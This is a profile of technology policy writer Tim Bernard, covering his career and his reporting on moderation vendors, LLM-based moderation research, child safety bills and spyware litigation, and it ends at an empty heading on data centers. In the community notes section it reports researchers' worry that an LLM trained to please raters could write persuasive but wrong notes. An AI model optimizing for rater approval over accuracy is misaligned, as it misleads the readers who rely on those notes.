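# Tim Bernard: from content moderation to writing for Tech Policy Press

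## Bernard's career and role at Tech Policy Press

Tim Bernard is a technology policy analyst and writer who specializes in content moderation, the work of deciding which user posts an online service removes, labels, restricts or leaves up, and carrying out those decisions. He used to lead a content moderation team at the investment site Seeking Alpha. Since at least 2023, he has written about moderation and related laws and lawsuits, mostly for Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit US outlet that covers technology and democracy. Before writing for Tech Policy Press, he also earned a philosophy degree and a master's in Talmud, held several jobs in education and completed an MBA.

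### The field and the outlet

Content moderation starts with written rules, and United States law leaves most of those rules to platforms, the online services that host or distribute users' posts. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, explains that Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, makes users liable for their own posts and largely shields the websites that host them. The First Amendment and property rights separately protect a website owner's choice to refuse material. Companies have used that freedom to write their own rules, under names such as "community standards" or "guidelines".

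Typically, software or a complaint from another user flags a post, a person or a program compares it with the platform's rules, and the platform acts or lets the post stand. Many users first learn that a rule exists when they break it, often by accident. The rules differ between platforms and use specialized terms, and companies disclose little about how they enforce them. Someone who has enforced the rules therefore knows things that an outsider can't learn from reading them, and this knowledge is the main thing Bernard's background adds to his writing.

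Trust and safety is the profession that protects users of online services from abuse, fraud and harmful content. Content moderation is one part of it. In *The Evolving Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*, Bernard (2023) placed companies that verify identities or look for scams on dating sites on "the fraud side of the industry", separate from companies that classify posts. In Tech Policy Press' *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present and Future*, a speaker who advised early platform staff recalls that they did not yet call their work trust and safety. Del Harvey, who led this work at Twitter for years, described the job at the time as copyright, spam and hate. By July 2023 the profession had an annual convention, TrustCon, whose second meeting drew more than 800 people, including Bernard.

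Tech Policy Press publishes reporting, analysis and opinion by journalists, lawyers, technologists, advocates and researchers. It covers subjects including the concentration of corporate power, surveillance and election integrity. It also produces a podcast, holds events and runs a fellowship program. Its stated aim is to "advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy".

Justin Hendrix, who had worked at The Economist and run NYC Media Lab, founded Tech Policy Press with Bryan Jones. The two founders provided most of the initial funding, along with small donations from individuals. The Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation gave grants in 2022, and Reset.tech gave one in 2023. The donors listed for 2024 and 2025 include the MacArthur and Ford foundations. The outlet's funding matters because Bernard writes about the regulation of large platforms. The only technology company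 among its listed donors is DuckDuckGo, whose search engine competes with Google's. Tech Policy Press states that it makes editorial decisions independently of donors and that the opinions in its articles, including Bernard's, belong to their authors.

### Before the MBA

The best source for Bernard's earlier life is Tech Policy Press' three-sentence biography, *Tim Bernard*. It lists his Cornell Tech MBA, his leadership of Seeking Alpha's moderation team, work "in various capacities in the education sector", an MA in Talmud and a BA in philosophy. It doesn't include any dates or the universities where he earned the MA and BA.

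The Org's *Tim Bernard*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, lists a philosophy BA from the University of Bristol, in England, an exchange program at the University of Maryland, and an MA from The Jewish Theological Seminary, a center of Conservative Judaism in New York. The entry doesn't give the subject of the MA. Tech Policy Press gives the subject, Talmud, but not the school, so it is safe enough to infer that Bernard's MA in Talmud is from the seminary.

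The directory also lists the jobs behind "various capacities". Bernard taught at Hannah Senesh Community Day School, a Jewish school in Brooklyn, and was grants and communications manager at PELIE, a nonprofit that worked on Jewish education. At the seminary he was Director of Digital Learning and Engagement, running online learning for the general public. The Org lists the school and PELIE as "earlier roles", which puts them before both the seminary job and his content moderation job at Seeking Alpha. It doesn't show which of those two came first.

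The Org cites no sources, and the only date it gives, for Bernard's start at Tech Policy Press, has problems discussed below. The two accounts agree wherever they overlap, which gives some support to the job titles. But both may be based on Bernard's own description of himself, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence.

Seeking Alpha is a website where investors publish articles about stocks and funds, and readers argue with them in the comments. Moderating such a site involves the same insults and spam as a general social network, but also posts that can cost readers their savings, such as false claims about a company or praise from someone with an undisclosed stake in it.

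Little is documented about Bernard's part in that work. Tech Policy Press credits him with leading the team, and The Org, a directory, lists his title as Content Moderation Lead. The Org also says he streamlined moderation processes during a period of significant user growth, but it gives no figures for either and the line reads like a résumé, so it deserves little weight. Neither source links him to a particular rule on the site or gives the size of the team.

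### From the MBA to policy writing

The first firm date in the record is May 22, 2023, when Tech Policy Press published *144 State Bills Aim to Secure Child Online Safety As Congress Flounders* (Bernard, 2023). According to its byline, Bernard had "recently completed" an MBA at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's graduate campus in New York City, where he had focused on tech policy and on trust and safety. So he had turned toward policy while still a student, and his articles came out of an interest he already had. The byline doesn't include a reason for his change of field.

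He was probably working with the outlet before that article appeared. *What is Secure?* (Hendrix, Sinders and colleagues, 2023), a report on messaging apps that Bernard co-wrote with five others, came out a month later, on June 20, 2023. The research for it ran from September 2022 through May 2023. Tech Policy Press produced the report with the firm Convocation Research & Design, with funding from the Omidyar Network. The team examined six apps, including Signal, WhatsApp and Telegram. They reviewed the technology, the design and the companies' policies, interviewed experts, and did fieldwork with abortion rights activists in New Orleans and journalists in Delhi, who had reason to worry about surveillance.

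Their main finding was that good cryptography does not make an app secure. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. At the time, Telegram and Meta's Messenger did not turn it on by default, and labels such as "secret chat" and "private chat" confused users. Unencrypted backups were another weakness. Only Signal had taken steps to hide metadata, the record of who is in contact with whom. Many of the users the team met relied on what the report calls "security folklore", and some had concluded that there was no safe way to communicate.

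The report also argued that new laws in many countries, including democracies, threatened to break encryption, and it urged policymakers and industry to defend encryption. Bernard was one of its six named authors. The published summary does not list each author's contribution, so it is unclear from it whether he handled the policy review, which would have suited his training, or something else.

Bernard later also worked outside the outlet. Bernard (2024), in *Eight Questions to Ask About Children's Online Harms Legislation (and Beyond)*, mentions a recent white paper for Stanford's Program on Platform Regulation, *Legislative Approaches to Combating Online Harms to Children*. Stanford's page for the paper introduces him as a "tech policy analyst". In November 2024, a writer of a Tech Policy Press guide to platforms' post-election moderation policies publicly thanked him, Hendrix and two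 others.

Bernard reposted those thanks on the social network Bluesky, where his profile reads "Tech policy, trust & safety" and links to a personal website that collects his writing. In 2025 he posted links there to his new Tech Policy Press articles on TikTok, spyware, data centers and the use of AI in moderation, the last of them on October 30. In June and July he also announced updates to earlier articles after new facts came in.

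The table sets out which source supports each step. Where it says "undated", the order of the rows proves nothing.

| Step | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| BA in philosophy | Undated, before the MBA | Tech Policy Press; university from The Org |
| MA in Talmud | Undated, before the MBA | Tech Policy Press; seminary from The Org |
| Jobs in education | Undated | Tech Policy Press; employers and titles from The Org |
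| Head of moderation team, Seeking Alpha | Undated, before May 2023 | Tech Policy Press, The Org |
| Start at Tech Policy Press | November 2022 (weak) | The Org |
| Cornell Tech MBA | Complete by May 22, 2023 | Byline of Bernard |
| Report on messaging apps | June 20, 2023 | Hendrix and colleagues |
| Writing for Unitary, an AI moderation company | Under way on July 24, 2023 | Disclosure by Bernard |
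| Stanford white paper | Out by April 1, 2024 | Bernard |
| Article on AI in moderation | October 30, 2025 | Bluesky post by Bernard |

### Contributor or fellow

The Org calls Bernard a "Tech Policy Press Fellow" and dates his work there from November 2022. The outlet's site lists him under "Contributors". A fellow at Tech Policy Press has a place in a selective program with editorial guidance and monthly meetings, whereas a contributor is someone whose articles the outlet publishes.

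The directory's start date for Bernard's fellowship is nine months before the program began in August 2023, according to Hendrix (2023) in *Announcing the Inaugural Tech Policy Press Fellowship Cohort*. Bernard is not among the seven fellows chosen for the first cohort, in 2024, from close to 900 applicants. He is also not among the ten fellows whom Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) presented in January 2026 in *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows*.

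The remaining cohort is from 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program* lists 25 fellows across three cohorts, so eight people held places that year. The outlet's descriptions of its writers suggest that Bernard was not one of them. In March 2025, its summary of an article by Eryk Salvaggio introduced the writer as "Tech Policy Press fellow Eryk Salvaggio", while its summaries of Bernard's articles in January, September and October gave only his name. His biography on the site doesn't use the word "fellow" either. A place in 2025 would also not explain a start in 2022.

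Whoever wrote The Org's entry may have used "fellow" loosely, before the outlet had a program of that name, for a person on a research project. November 2022 falls within the months when Bernard's co-authors were studying messaging apps, but that overlap is the only support for this reading, and "contributor" is still the title the outlet itself uses. The outlet's masthead doesn't list Bernard among its seven staff, who range from Hendrix, the chief executive and editor, to three contributing editors.

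### Work for Unitary

Bernard has also written for a company in the industry he covers. In his July 2023 article on vendors, the outside companies that sell moderation staff, software or investigations to platforms, he mentions a young firm called Unitary and adds in brackets, "disclosure: I also write for Unitary". He did not say what he wrote, for how long, or on what terms.

Unitary sells AI systems that moderate content for platforms and brands, and its selling point is that they consider context. The models are multimodal, so they analyze the images and words in a video together, where a simpler tool might judge each alone and miss their combined meaning. In October 2023, a few months after Bernard's disclosure, the company raised $15 million from investors. TNW (2023), a technology news site, linked the timing to regulation, reporting that two laws had widened the market for Unitary's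 product. Britain had just passed its Online Safety Bill, with fines of up to £18 million or 10% of a company's global revenue, whichever is larger, and platforms had begun to face duties under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

Bernard was writing about platform regulation while also writing for a business that stood to gain from it, which is a real but modest conflict of interest. The vendor article gives Unitary one sentence, between the older firm Hive and a free Google tool. That sentence is favorable, crediting Unitary with a "greater understanding" of a video's context, but the disclosure appears right beside it.

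His later writing does not read like promotion for vendors. In the April 2024 article on child safety laws, Bernard gave readers eight questions to ask of any new bill, including which companies would profit from it. He pointed to vendors "only too happy to provide compliance services", and the first service he listed was classifying harmful content, which is Unitary's business.

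## Reporting on moderation companies and AI moderators

Bernard reported his July 2023 article on vendors, which included the Unitary disclosure, from the TrustCon convention. It had been a bad year for the profession. Elon Musk had bought Twitter the previous October and made deep cuts to its trust and safety operation, and Meta, Google and Amazon had followed with cuts and hiring freezes. TrustCon still sold out, and Bernard wrote that the mood was upbeat and that attendance, at over 800, was about three times the previous year's.

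The people he met gave two reasons for their optimism. The first was that platforms will always need some moderation, because users won't put up with a site full of abuse, and generative AI was making abusive content easier to produce. The second was that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was about to create a lot of new work.

### Three kinds of vendor

Bernard sorted the vendors by what a platform buys from them: people, a complete system or a single tool.

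Outsourcing companies employ most first-level moderators, who make the initial decision on a post. Many of these companies are decades old, and their main business is usually customer service call centers. One unnamed attendee estimated that there are about 100,000 of these moderators. Bernard does not explain how the attendee reached that number, so it is only a rough guide to scale. His main example is TaskUs, where a senior vice president admitted that moderation revenue had been flat for a few years and that clients had moved work offshore to save money. Labeling data for machine-learning models was a growing part of the company's business.

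Bernard uses the term "moderation platforms" for software in which a client can run its whole moderation operation. ActiveFence started by gathering intelligence on harmful content, then built a platform he considered plausibly the most complete, with a free basic version for small sites. Tremau, a French competitor, sold compliance advice as well as software, and two of its leaders had worked on drafting the DSA.

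Single tools do one job. LegitScript, for instance, finds illegal sales on online marketplaces, which requires knowing the law in many countries. Bernard warned that this group overlaps with others. For example, Safer, from the nonprofit Thorn, detects only child sexual abuse material but also includes a full system for handling it.

Bernard attributed the growth of these companies partly to staff cuts, which left platforms less able and less inclined to build their own moderation software. As DSA duties approached, subscribing to a product advertised as already compliant also looked attractive. Bernard also saw a safety benefit, since a vendor with many clients can spot a new kind of abuse on one site and protect the others from it. Cybersecurity and fraud prevention had developed in the same way, and large companies now routinely buy outside services in both fields.

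Much of this came from vendors at an event that many of them sponsored, but Bernard also reported facts that weakened their sales pitch. Some of the startups were closing deals more slowly, and he would be surprised if any trust and safety budget was growing. The vendors were reluctant to tell him whose jobs they might replace. Cuts push work out to vendors but also shrink the budgets that pay for it, and the article doesn't establish which effect is larger.

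He warned that if a handful of companies held most of the tools and expertise, every platform would depend on their choices and their survival. He cited an Atlantic Council report that found platforms tended to buy trust and safety startups and keep the technology for themselves, and that called for more shared and open-source tools. In his own interviews, he also learned that ActiveFence's chief executive planned to use part of the $100 million the company had just raised to buy smaller rivals.

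### Later views of the vendor market

In *Trust & Safety for Investors*, Bernard (2024) reviewed a market report by the consultancy Duco that argued for investing in these vendors. Duco identified 222 companies, about 62 of which seemed to be software firms with trust and safety as their core business. Its three main groups of companies matched Bernard's. Duco also estimated how much platforms could spend on such services and how much they already paid vendors. A philanthropic fund paid for the report. Bernard listed the fund's apparent backers, including Google and Discord, and noted that one of them, the Omidyar Network, had also given a grant to Tech Policy Press.

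He thought the report had too little to say about risk. Duco had discussed three: the biggest platforms keep much of the work in-house, software gets cheaper over time, and moderators at outsourcing companies might unionize. Bernard added four more:

- Large platforms had cut trust and safety without always hurting their standing, so others might decide to spend less too.
- If those platforms started hiring again, they could lure skilled people back from vendors.
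- Regulation and better AI could make competing products nearly identical.
- Governments might license favored vendors and shut out the rest.

The point about cuts is the most damaging, and it is hard to reconcile with the confidence Bernard had met at TrustCon. If a platform can drop much of its moderation and keep its users, vendors have less guaranteed demand than they expected. Bernard, who counted himself among "those of us who believe in the importance of the field," called the report highly valuable.

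Two years after the original article, Shulruff, Wright and Lazarus (2025) redrew Bernard's map in *Online Safety Depends on a Growing Trust and Safety Vendor Ecosystem*. They sort services into identification (reviewing content), tooling (the software around that review) and expertise. This groups vendors by task rather than by type of company, so an outsourced moderator and an AI classifier both fall under identification. The grouping suits a market in which one firm may sell all three services.

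Researchers' interviews with trust and safety workers in 2023 and 2024 support half of Bernard's explanation. The workers connected the layoffs with the rise of vendors, but founders of tooling companies said the DSA had brought in fewer customers than many people expected. The law mostly regulates process, and by July 2025 the European Commission had not issued any substantial fines under it. Smaller platforms therefore wanted their paperwork right and on time, and they hired consultants and auditors instead of buying expensive software, so Tremau's decision to sell advice separately looks shrewd in hindsight.

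Shulruff and colleagues worry more than Bernard did about platforms becoming dependent on vendors. A platform that handles its appeals and regulatory reports through a vendor's software may find it too costly to switch, because so much else is built on that software. They add that vendors profit from stricter laws and so have a reason to want them.

They also explain why large language models (LLMs) changed this business. Startups in the mid-2010s sold classifiers, machine-learning models that assign content to categories such as "likely hate speech". Many customers needed a classifier tuned to their own rules, but few could afford one. An LLM can take a new rule written in plain language, so in principle one model can serve every customer.

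### How a model applies a written policy

In *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025), Bernard reported from a trust and safety research conference at Stanford University in September 2025. Meta had already announced in January that LLMs would give a second opinion on some content, and TikTok had said in August that it would lay off moderators in favor of AI.

To moderate with an LLM, a platform gives the model its written policy and a post, and asks whether the post breaks the policy. The policy typically defines the harm, lists what counts and what doesn't, and includes some borderline examples. The model returns a label, and the platform's software then removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a person. A traditional classifier learns from posts that people have labeled, not from the policy itself, so changing the policy requires new labels and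 retraining.

Dave Willner, who gave the opening keynote, had been an executive at Facebook and OpenAI's first head of trust and safety. He thinks a small model built for this one job suits platforms better than a large general-purpose one because it costs less to run and has fewer built-in assumptions about what is offensive. It also lets a policy team test a new wording immediately, whereas retraining classifiers or outsourced moderators takes months. Willner compared current practice to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". He has a commercial interest because he and Samidh Chakrabarti, another former Facebook employee, founded Zentropi, which sells such models.

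Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) published their method in *CoPE*, which describes a model with 9 billion parameters, the numerical settings that a model learns in training. They estimate that this is about 1% of the size of the leading models, and the model runs on a single consumer-grade graphics chip. Size matters because a platform earns very little on each post and may make billions of decisions a day, while a call to a large model can cost cents. Speed matters too, and the paper sets a limit of 100 milliseconds for checking posts before they appear. It gives the model's response time only as under 200 milliseconds, so the model may miss its developers' own target.

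For training, the team wrote policies that contradict one another and labeled the same posts under each. A post with a mild ethnic stereotype might violate a broad policy that bans even microaggressions but be allowed under a narrow one that bans only violent threats against a few groups. A model that has only learned what hate speech tends to look like will get one of those wrong, so the model has to follow the policy it is given to get both right.

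For this to work, each policy has to be clear enough that readers agree on what it requires. The team had an LLM reword each policy without changing its meaning, ran a labeling tool on both versions, and looked at the posts where the labels differed. They revised the wording and repeated the process until the two sets of labels nearly matched. This saved a great deal of human work, but because people reviewed mainly the mismatches, any mistake the tool made under both wordings probably stayed in the answer key.

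The team then compared CoPE with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now well out of date. On the team's own hate speech test, CoPE caught 93% of violating posts and GPT-4o caught 78%. But 11% of CoPE's flags were mistaken, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's. On an outside hate speech dataset, the two had the same overall score. CoPE did worst on harassment, where almost a third of its flags were wrong, though GPT-4o missed 83% of the harassment.

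A small model could match a much larger one of its day, with a different balance of errors. The tests used only US English, so the paper doesn't answer the questions about other languages and cultures that Willner listed as open in his talk. The developers also left out policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, though plenty of real moderation requires those judgments.

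### Mistaking counterspeech for hate

Kristina Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, presented counterspeech as a case where the speaker's intention is decisive. Counterspeech answers hateful or false claims, and people usually have to repeat a claim to answer it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "the charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions a hateful claim to rebut it. Many platforms' policies allow such rebuttals even though they ban the claim itself.

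According to Bernard, Gligorić said that LLMs, including the newest commercial ones, fail to tell counterspeech from the speech it opposes in at least 15–20% of cases. The study behind the talk shows why we can't assume that each of these errors means someone lost a post for arguing against bigotry.

In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked models whether a text uses harmful language or only mentions it. They separately asked whether the text is hate speech or misinformation, which is closer to what a moderator decides. GPT-4, the best model they tested, made far fewer mistakes about counterspeech on the second question than on the first, but it missed more of the harmful posts. The table converts its error rates into numbers of posts.

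| GPT-4's mistakes per 10,000 posts | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech mistaken for use of the harmful language | 2,000 | 2,344 |
| Counterspeech labeled harmful | 889 | 1,021 |
| Counterspeech labeled harmful, with the improved prompt | 155 | 418 |
| Harmful posts missed | 2,000 | 802 |
| Harmful posts missed, with the improved prompt | 2,239 | 1,043 |

The wrongful removals would number around 900 to 1,000, about half the number the headline rate would give. That is still a lot of people to punish for counterspeech, which platforms say they want. The two kinds of error are also connected, since GPT-4 wrongly labeled 16% of the counterspeech as harmful where it had confused mention with use, and under 5% where it had not.

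The improved prompt used chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to reason step by step before it answers. It also explained the distinction between use and mention, stated that a mention is not in itself harmful, and gave examples. Bernard credits chain-of-thought prompting with the improvement, but either the examples or the instruction alone had already removed a good part of the error. The full prompt cut wrongful labels by 83% for hate speech and 59% for misinformation. It also made the model miss about 240 more harmful posts in every 10,000, a trade-off most platforms would probably accept.

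The hate speech sample was small, so the 20% error rate has a margin of almost 9 points either way. GPT-4 is also old now. Bernard's mention of the latest models suggests that Gligorić had newer results by the time of the talk, but Bernard doesn't name the models. GPT-4 also wrongly flagged 12% of the replies defending Jewish people and about 1% of those defending women, so an average error rate can hide a serious problem for one group.

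Ratnakar Pawar, an engineer at Sony PlayStation, described a related fault in older classifiers. They flagged posts that celebrated certain groups because those groups appeared mostly as targets of abuse in the past moderation decisions the classifiers had learned from. His team used LLMs to write more balanced training examples. Bernard reports that false alarms fell without the classifiers missing more abuse, but he gives no numbers.

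### Judges, explainers and note writers

Users may not accept an AI moderator even if it becomes more accurate. Matthew Katsaros of Yale Law School told the conference that studies since 2022 had broadly found people trust automated moderation less than human moderation. When his own team asked people to play users whose post had been removed, they again rated LLMs below humans as decision makers. They responded better to LLMs that explained a decision and helped them understand the rules.

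Stanford University's agenda, *Trust & Safety Research Conference 2025* (2025), lists the talk as "Addressing the Trust Deficit in AI Driven Content Moderation", but the experiment appears to be unpublished. Bernard doesn't give its sample size or effect size, so it deserves less weight than Gligorić's work. It does fit an earlier argument by Katsaros, Kim and Tyler (2023). In *Online Content Moderation*, they considered whether people can feel fairly treated by a process with no human involved, and concluded that platforms can build the conditions for that feeling into automated decisions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposed a similar division of labor for hard cases, with the model supplying reasons and a human expert deciding.

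Haiwen Li, a doctoral student at MIT, applied the same idea to community notes, the short corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, would let LLMs write notes alongside people but leave all the rating to people. The ratings feed a formula that predicts how a given person will rate a given note:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

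If only one political camp likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for the praise and the note's helpfulness score stays low. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other support it. Li's team would also use the ratings to train the LLMs to write notes with this broad appeal.

Li and colleagues worry that a model trained to please raters could write notes that are persuasive and seem well sourced but are wrong. They also think LLMs could produce more notes than volunteers can rate, and that human writers might lose interest. Bernard describes the training process as something the team had already developed. The June 2025 paper proposes it and sets out a research agenda, though Li may have had later results to present at Stanford. Three members of the team worked on Community Notes at X.

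### Bernard's view of AI moderation

Bernard was fairly optimistic after the conference. He saw "genuine potential" for LLMs to replace human moderators and older classifiers, and to help at many other points in moderation. He wrote that growing adoption "seems inevitable", and he wanted independent researchers, regulators and people inside the industry to make sure that LLMs serve the public and don't just make moderation cheap. He also asked whether AI moderation would deepen users' distrust, and whether there were other undiscovered flaws like the one Gligorić studied.

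His worries about AI here are practical, about errors, trust and cost. He does not appear to have published a view on the risk that advanced AI could cause a disaster for humanity, and his articles on moderation give no basis for guessing at one.

Nine months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, started from the same premise and made further demands. In 2020 it had urged platforms to treat automated moderation as a temporary measure for the pandemic. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) accept that it is permanent and ask under what conditions companies should use it. Like Bernard, they see a benefit in sparing human moderators from disturbing material.

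Bernard counts replacing human moderators as part of the technology's potential, while York and McSherry want automation to help moderators, not replace them, and want humans to decide every appeal. York and McSherry also want companies to audit their vendors and to audit their own systems for bias, especially in languages with little training data. They want lawmakers to avoid rules that in effect force platforms to automate. Bernard's call for vigilance is vague by comparison.

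Their most striking figure is that Meta's algorithms for catching terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time, according to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Those were older systems, so the figure doesn't measure how LLMs perform, but it is a good reason to test LLMs in Arabic before trusting them with it. CoPE's results cover only English, so they don't show how well it would work in Arabic.

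One reply came from Checkstep, a moderation software vendor on Bernard's 2023 map. In its *who watches the automated watchmen*, a former member of Meta's adult nudity team recalls more than a million reported pieces of content a day and sees no alternative to automation at that volume. The writer thinks EFF's demand that automation be temporary has aged badly, but concedes that its demands for transparency and appeals hold up.

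Adoption has gone the way Bernard expected. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was rolling out more advanced AI systems to moderate its apps. *AI social media content moderation. What could possibly go wrong?* (WorldbyStorm, 2026) quotes a Guardian report from November in which Meta employees blamed the push to replace human moderators for mistakes with potentially sweeping political consequences. Several of them said that mass layoffs had hit the staff who review content especially hard. Their testimony doesn't show how often the new systems err, but it is directly relevant to EFF's demand for human appeals, because platforms need enough staff to hear them.

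## Surveys of laws on child safety, spyware and data centers

Besides reporting on the moderation industry, Bernard has surveyed legislation on online child safety, spyware and data centers. He usually collects as many bills or legal actions as he can find, sorts them by what they would require and of whom, and compares the groups. This method suits the United States, where dozens of state legislatures may take up the same problem in one year, often copying each other's bills.

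### The 144 child safety bills

For his May 2023 article, Bernard searched state legislative records and found that legislators in 43 states had introduced 144 bills that year that specifically aimed to protect children from harm on the internet. Congress also had several such bills, but he thought none of them were likely to become law.

The search tools on the legislatures' websites vary in quality, and many states were still introducing and amending bills. Bernard warned that his table was probably incomplete and asked readers to report significant omissions, so the true total is probably higher than 144.

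In what he called "very broad strokes", the bills split by party. Democrats tended to propose versions of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law that requires platforms to reduce harms to minors. Republicans tended to propose filters or age verification, often to keep children away from pornography. Design code bills typically require platforms to tell children when a parent is tracking them, while some of the age verification and parental consent bills require platforms to let parents see what their children do online. Many bills of both kinds would limit the data platforms collect about children.

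Bernard's commentary gives numbers only for smaller groups of bills, not for these two large ones. Two bills focus on addictive design, and bills in five states, some Republican and some Democratic, protect students' privacy, mainly from companies that sell technology to schools. Other bills would add internet safety to school lessons, extend criminal laws on enticing minors to cover online messages, or protect the data of users of all ages.

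Utah had already enacted three laws that year, two of which fit the Republican pattern. One requires age checks on pornographic sites, and the other makes social media companies verify ages, get parental consent for minors and restrict their use at night. The third, HB 311, bans design features that cause addiction in minors and exposes companies to lawsuits over harm to children. A Republican governor signed it, but its requirements are closer to the design bills that Bernard associates with Democrats. Common Sense Media's *Why Is There So Much Momentum for Protecting Kids Online?* (2023) describes it as very similar to a bill by a Democratic state senator in California.

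Bernard was surprised that so many states were copying laws that might not survive in court. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, was already challenging California's design code, and the adult industry's Free Speech Coalition was challenging Utah's age checks. He acknowledged that the sheer number of bills might seem to support critics who saw a moral panic, but he pointed to more careful proposals, such as the school lessons and the two bills on addictive design, whose narrow scope he thought might help them in court.

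A separate count by CCIA (2023), a trade association of technology companies, found over 150 bills in more than 35 states. LexisNexis (2023) cited the National Conference of State Legislatures, which by early August had found at least 35 states considering such bills and 11 enacting them. Bernard may have counted more states because his broad definition includes school lessons and criminal law.

Neither of those reports appears to use his figure. Kiplinger's *Lawmakers Debate Child Safety Online* is a better candidate. It reports "more than 100 state bills" in 2023 "per one estimate", and its examples include age checks, nighttime limits and school lessons, all of which Bernard had described. But Kiplinger doesn't name its source, so it is only plausible that the estimate is his.

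### The Stanford white paper

Bernard's white paper for Stanford's Program on Platform Regulation, probably from early 2024, extended the survey to other countries. According to Stanford's page, it covers the harms children are thought to face online, the main types of law and some unusual ones, and the legal and political obstacles to such laws.

In his companion article, which has eight questions for any new bill, Bernard discusses the trade-offs. The harms he names include cyberbullying, sexual exploitation, self-harm and violations of privacy. Adults suffer from all of these too, and he observes that bills rarely explain how the harm differs for children or why the remedy should apply only to them.

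He traces the laws to different ideas about childhood. An older obscenity tradition treats some material as harmful on moral grounds, with or without data showing harm. Children's rights advocates balance protection against a child's freedom online, while the parental rights movement wants parents to control what influences their children. These last two views probably explain why the 2023 bills differed on secret parental tracking.

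The table matches the main approaches in the article with the problems Bernard raises.

| Approach | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A general duty toward children | "Best interests" in design codes; "duty of care" in the federal Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) | Companies may not know what counts as compliance |
| Age checks or parental consent | State social media bills | Users must hand over personal data, and some lose access to lawful content |
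| Lawsuits over harm to a child | Several state bills | It is hard to prove that a platform caused the harm |
| Duties for others | Internet providers, device makers, schools | They may not be responsible for the harm or have money to prevent it |

These problems can make each other worse. A platform that faces a vague duty and serious legal risk may give minors only a very limited service. Vagueness also gives power to whoever enforces the law. Bernard reports a fear, which he says some evidence supported, that state attorneys general would use early versions of KOSA to discourage platforms from showing LGBTQ content to young people. He advised lawmakers that it may often be wiser to wait a year or two, then focus on measures that had proved legal, enforceable and effective.

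Marwick, Smith and colleagues criticize these laws more strongly than Bernard does. In *Children Online Safety Legislation (COSL)*, they argue that the laws would do little for vulnerable teenagers' mental health, which depends on many things besides technology. They also expect the laws to end anonymity on social media and cut teenagers off from information and communities they need. They would prefer a comprehensive privacy law, limits on data collection and better offline mental health care. Bernard shares their concern about privacy and expression, but he weighs it against protection and suspects that most people want "some balance".

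Common Sense Media, which helped get California's design code passed, sees a much stronger case for acting. It argues that social media is certainly one cause of high rates of depression and anxiety among young people, and that companies have known about the harm and ignored it. Under a design code, a company would have to identify how its features and use of data could hurt children, then remove or reduce the danger. This procedure partly addresses the complaint about vagueness, but it doesn't specify how much companies must reduce the danger.

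Much of the disagreement is about how much harm platforms cause. If they are doing serious damage now, more people will be harmed during a two-year wait, and Bernard's article doesn't try to estimate that harm. But people would give up privacy for very little benefit if the link between platforms and harm is weak. Bernard calls the causal links between online experiences and specific harms "notoriously difficult" to draw, which supports his caution about broad duties but can't show that waiting is safe.

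His doubts about copied laws have held up in part. Nearly 20 states enacted child privacy and safety laws between 2022 and April 2026, and many of those laws faced legal challenges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Child Online Safety Laws* (2026). *2025 State Landscape Online Safety* (2025), from the industry group CCIA, credits court victories with slowing the spread of design codes, though Nebraska and Vermont still enacted theirs in 2025. The Supreme Court let a Texas law requiring age checks for pornography stand, while lower courts have been stricter about social media laws, according to MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation.

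The U.S. House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 on June 29, 2026. In *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, Bernard (2026) called it a "sprawling collection of measures" built around KOSA and a children's privacy bill. The House left out the disputed duty of care (EDUCAUSE Review, *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act*, 2026), although KOSA's co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn had said any bill must include one. On August 5, a Senate committee advanced its own version of KOSA, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

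### The spyware primer

*Legal and Policy Responses to Spyware* (Bernard, 2025) categorizes legal actions as well as legislation. It focuses on commercial spyware, hacking software that companies sell to governments and that can often infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. Bernard wrote the primer after a May 2025 verdict in which a federal jury in California ordered NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus, to pay WhatsApp $167,696,000 for using WhatsApp's systems to infect phones.

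Bernard divides responses to spyware into court cases and government measures. WhatsApp and Apple both sued NSO for breaking their terms of service and violating the federal anti-hacking law, although Apple later dropped its case. Journalists from El Faro also claimed invasion of privacy, and the widow of the murdered Saudi dissident Jamal Khashoggi sued for emotional distress and negligence. Governments can limit what their own agencies buy, refuse export licenses, put companies on trade blacklists or impose sanctions. Spyware firms complicate sanctions by operating through shell companies and subsidiaries.

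He doesn't rank these options, and says that judging their strengths and weaknesses is beyond the article's scope. He passes on a warning from the law professor Asaf Lubin that the WhatsApp case sets little precedent for other victims, few of whom have Meta's money. The judge soon cut the award to a little over $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, according to a court report quoted in Pixel Envy's *NSO Group Banned From Using or Supplying WhatsApp Exploits*. Because NSO sells spyware, the ban may matter more to it than the money. Berger (2026), in *Litigating Commercial Spyware*, has since used the NSO cases in the United States and Israel to examine whether private lawsuits can substitute for regulation.

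### The data center bills

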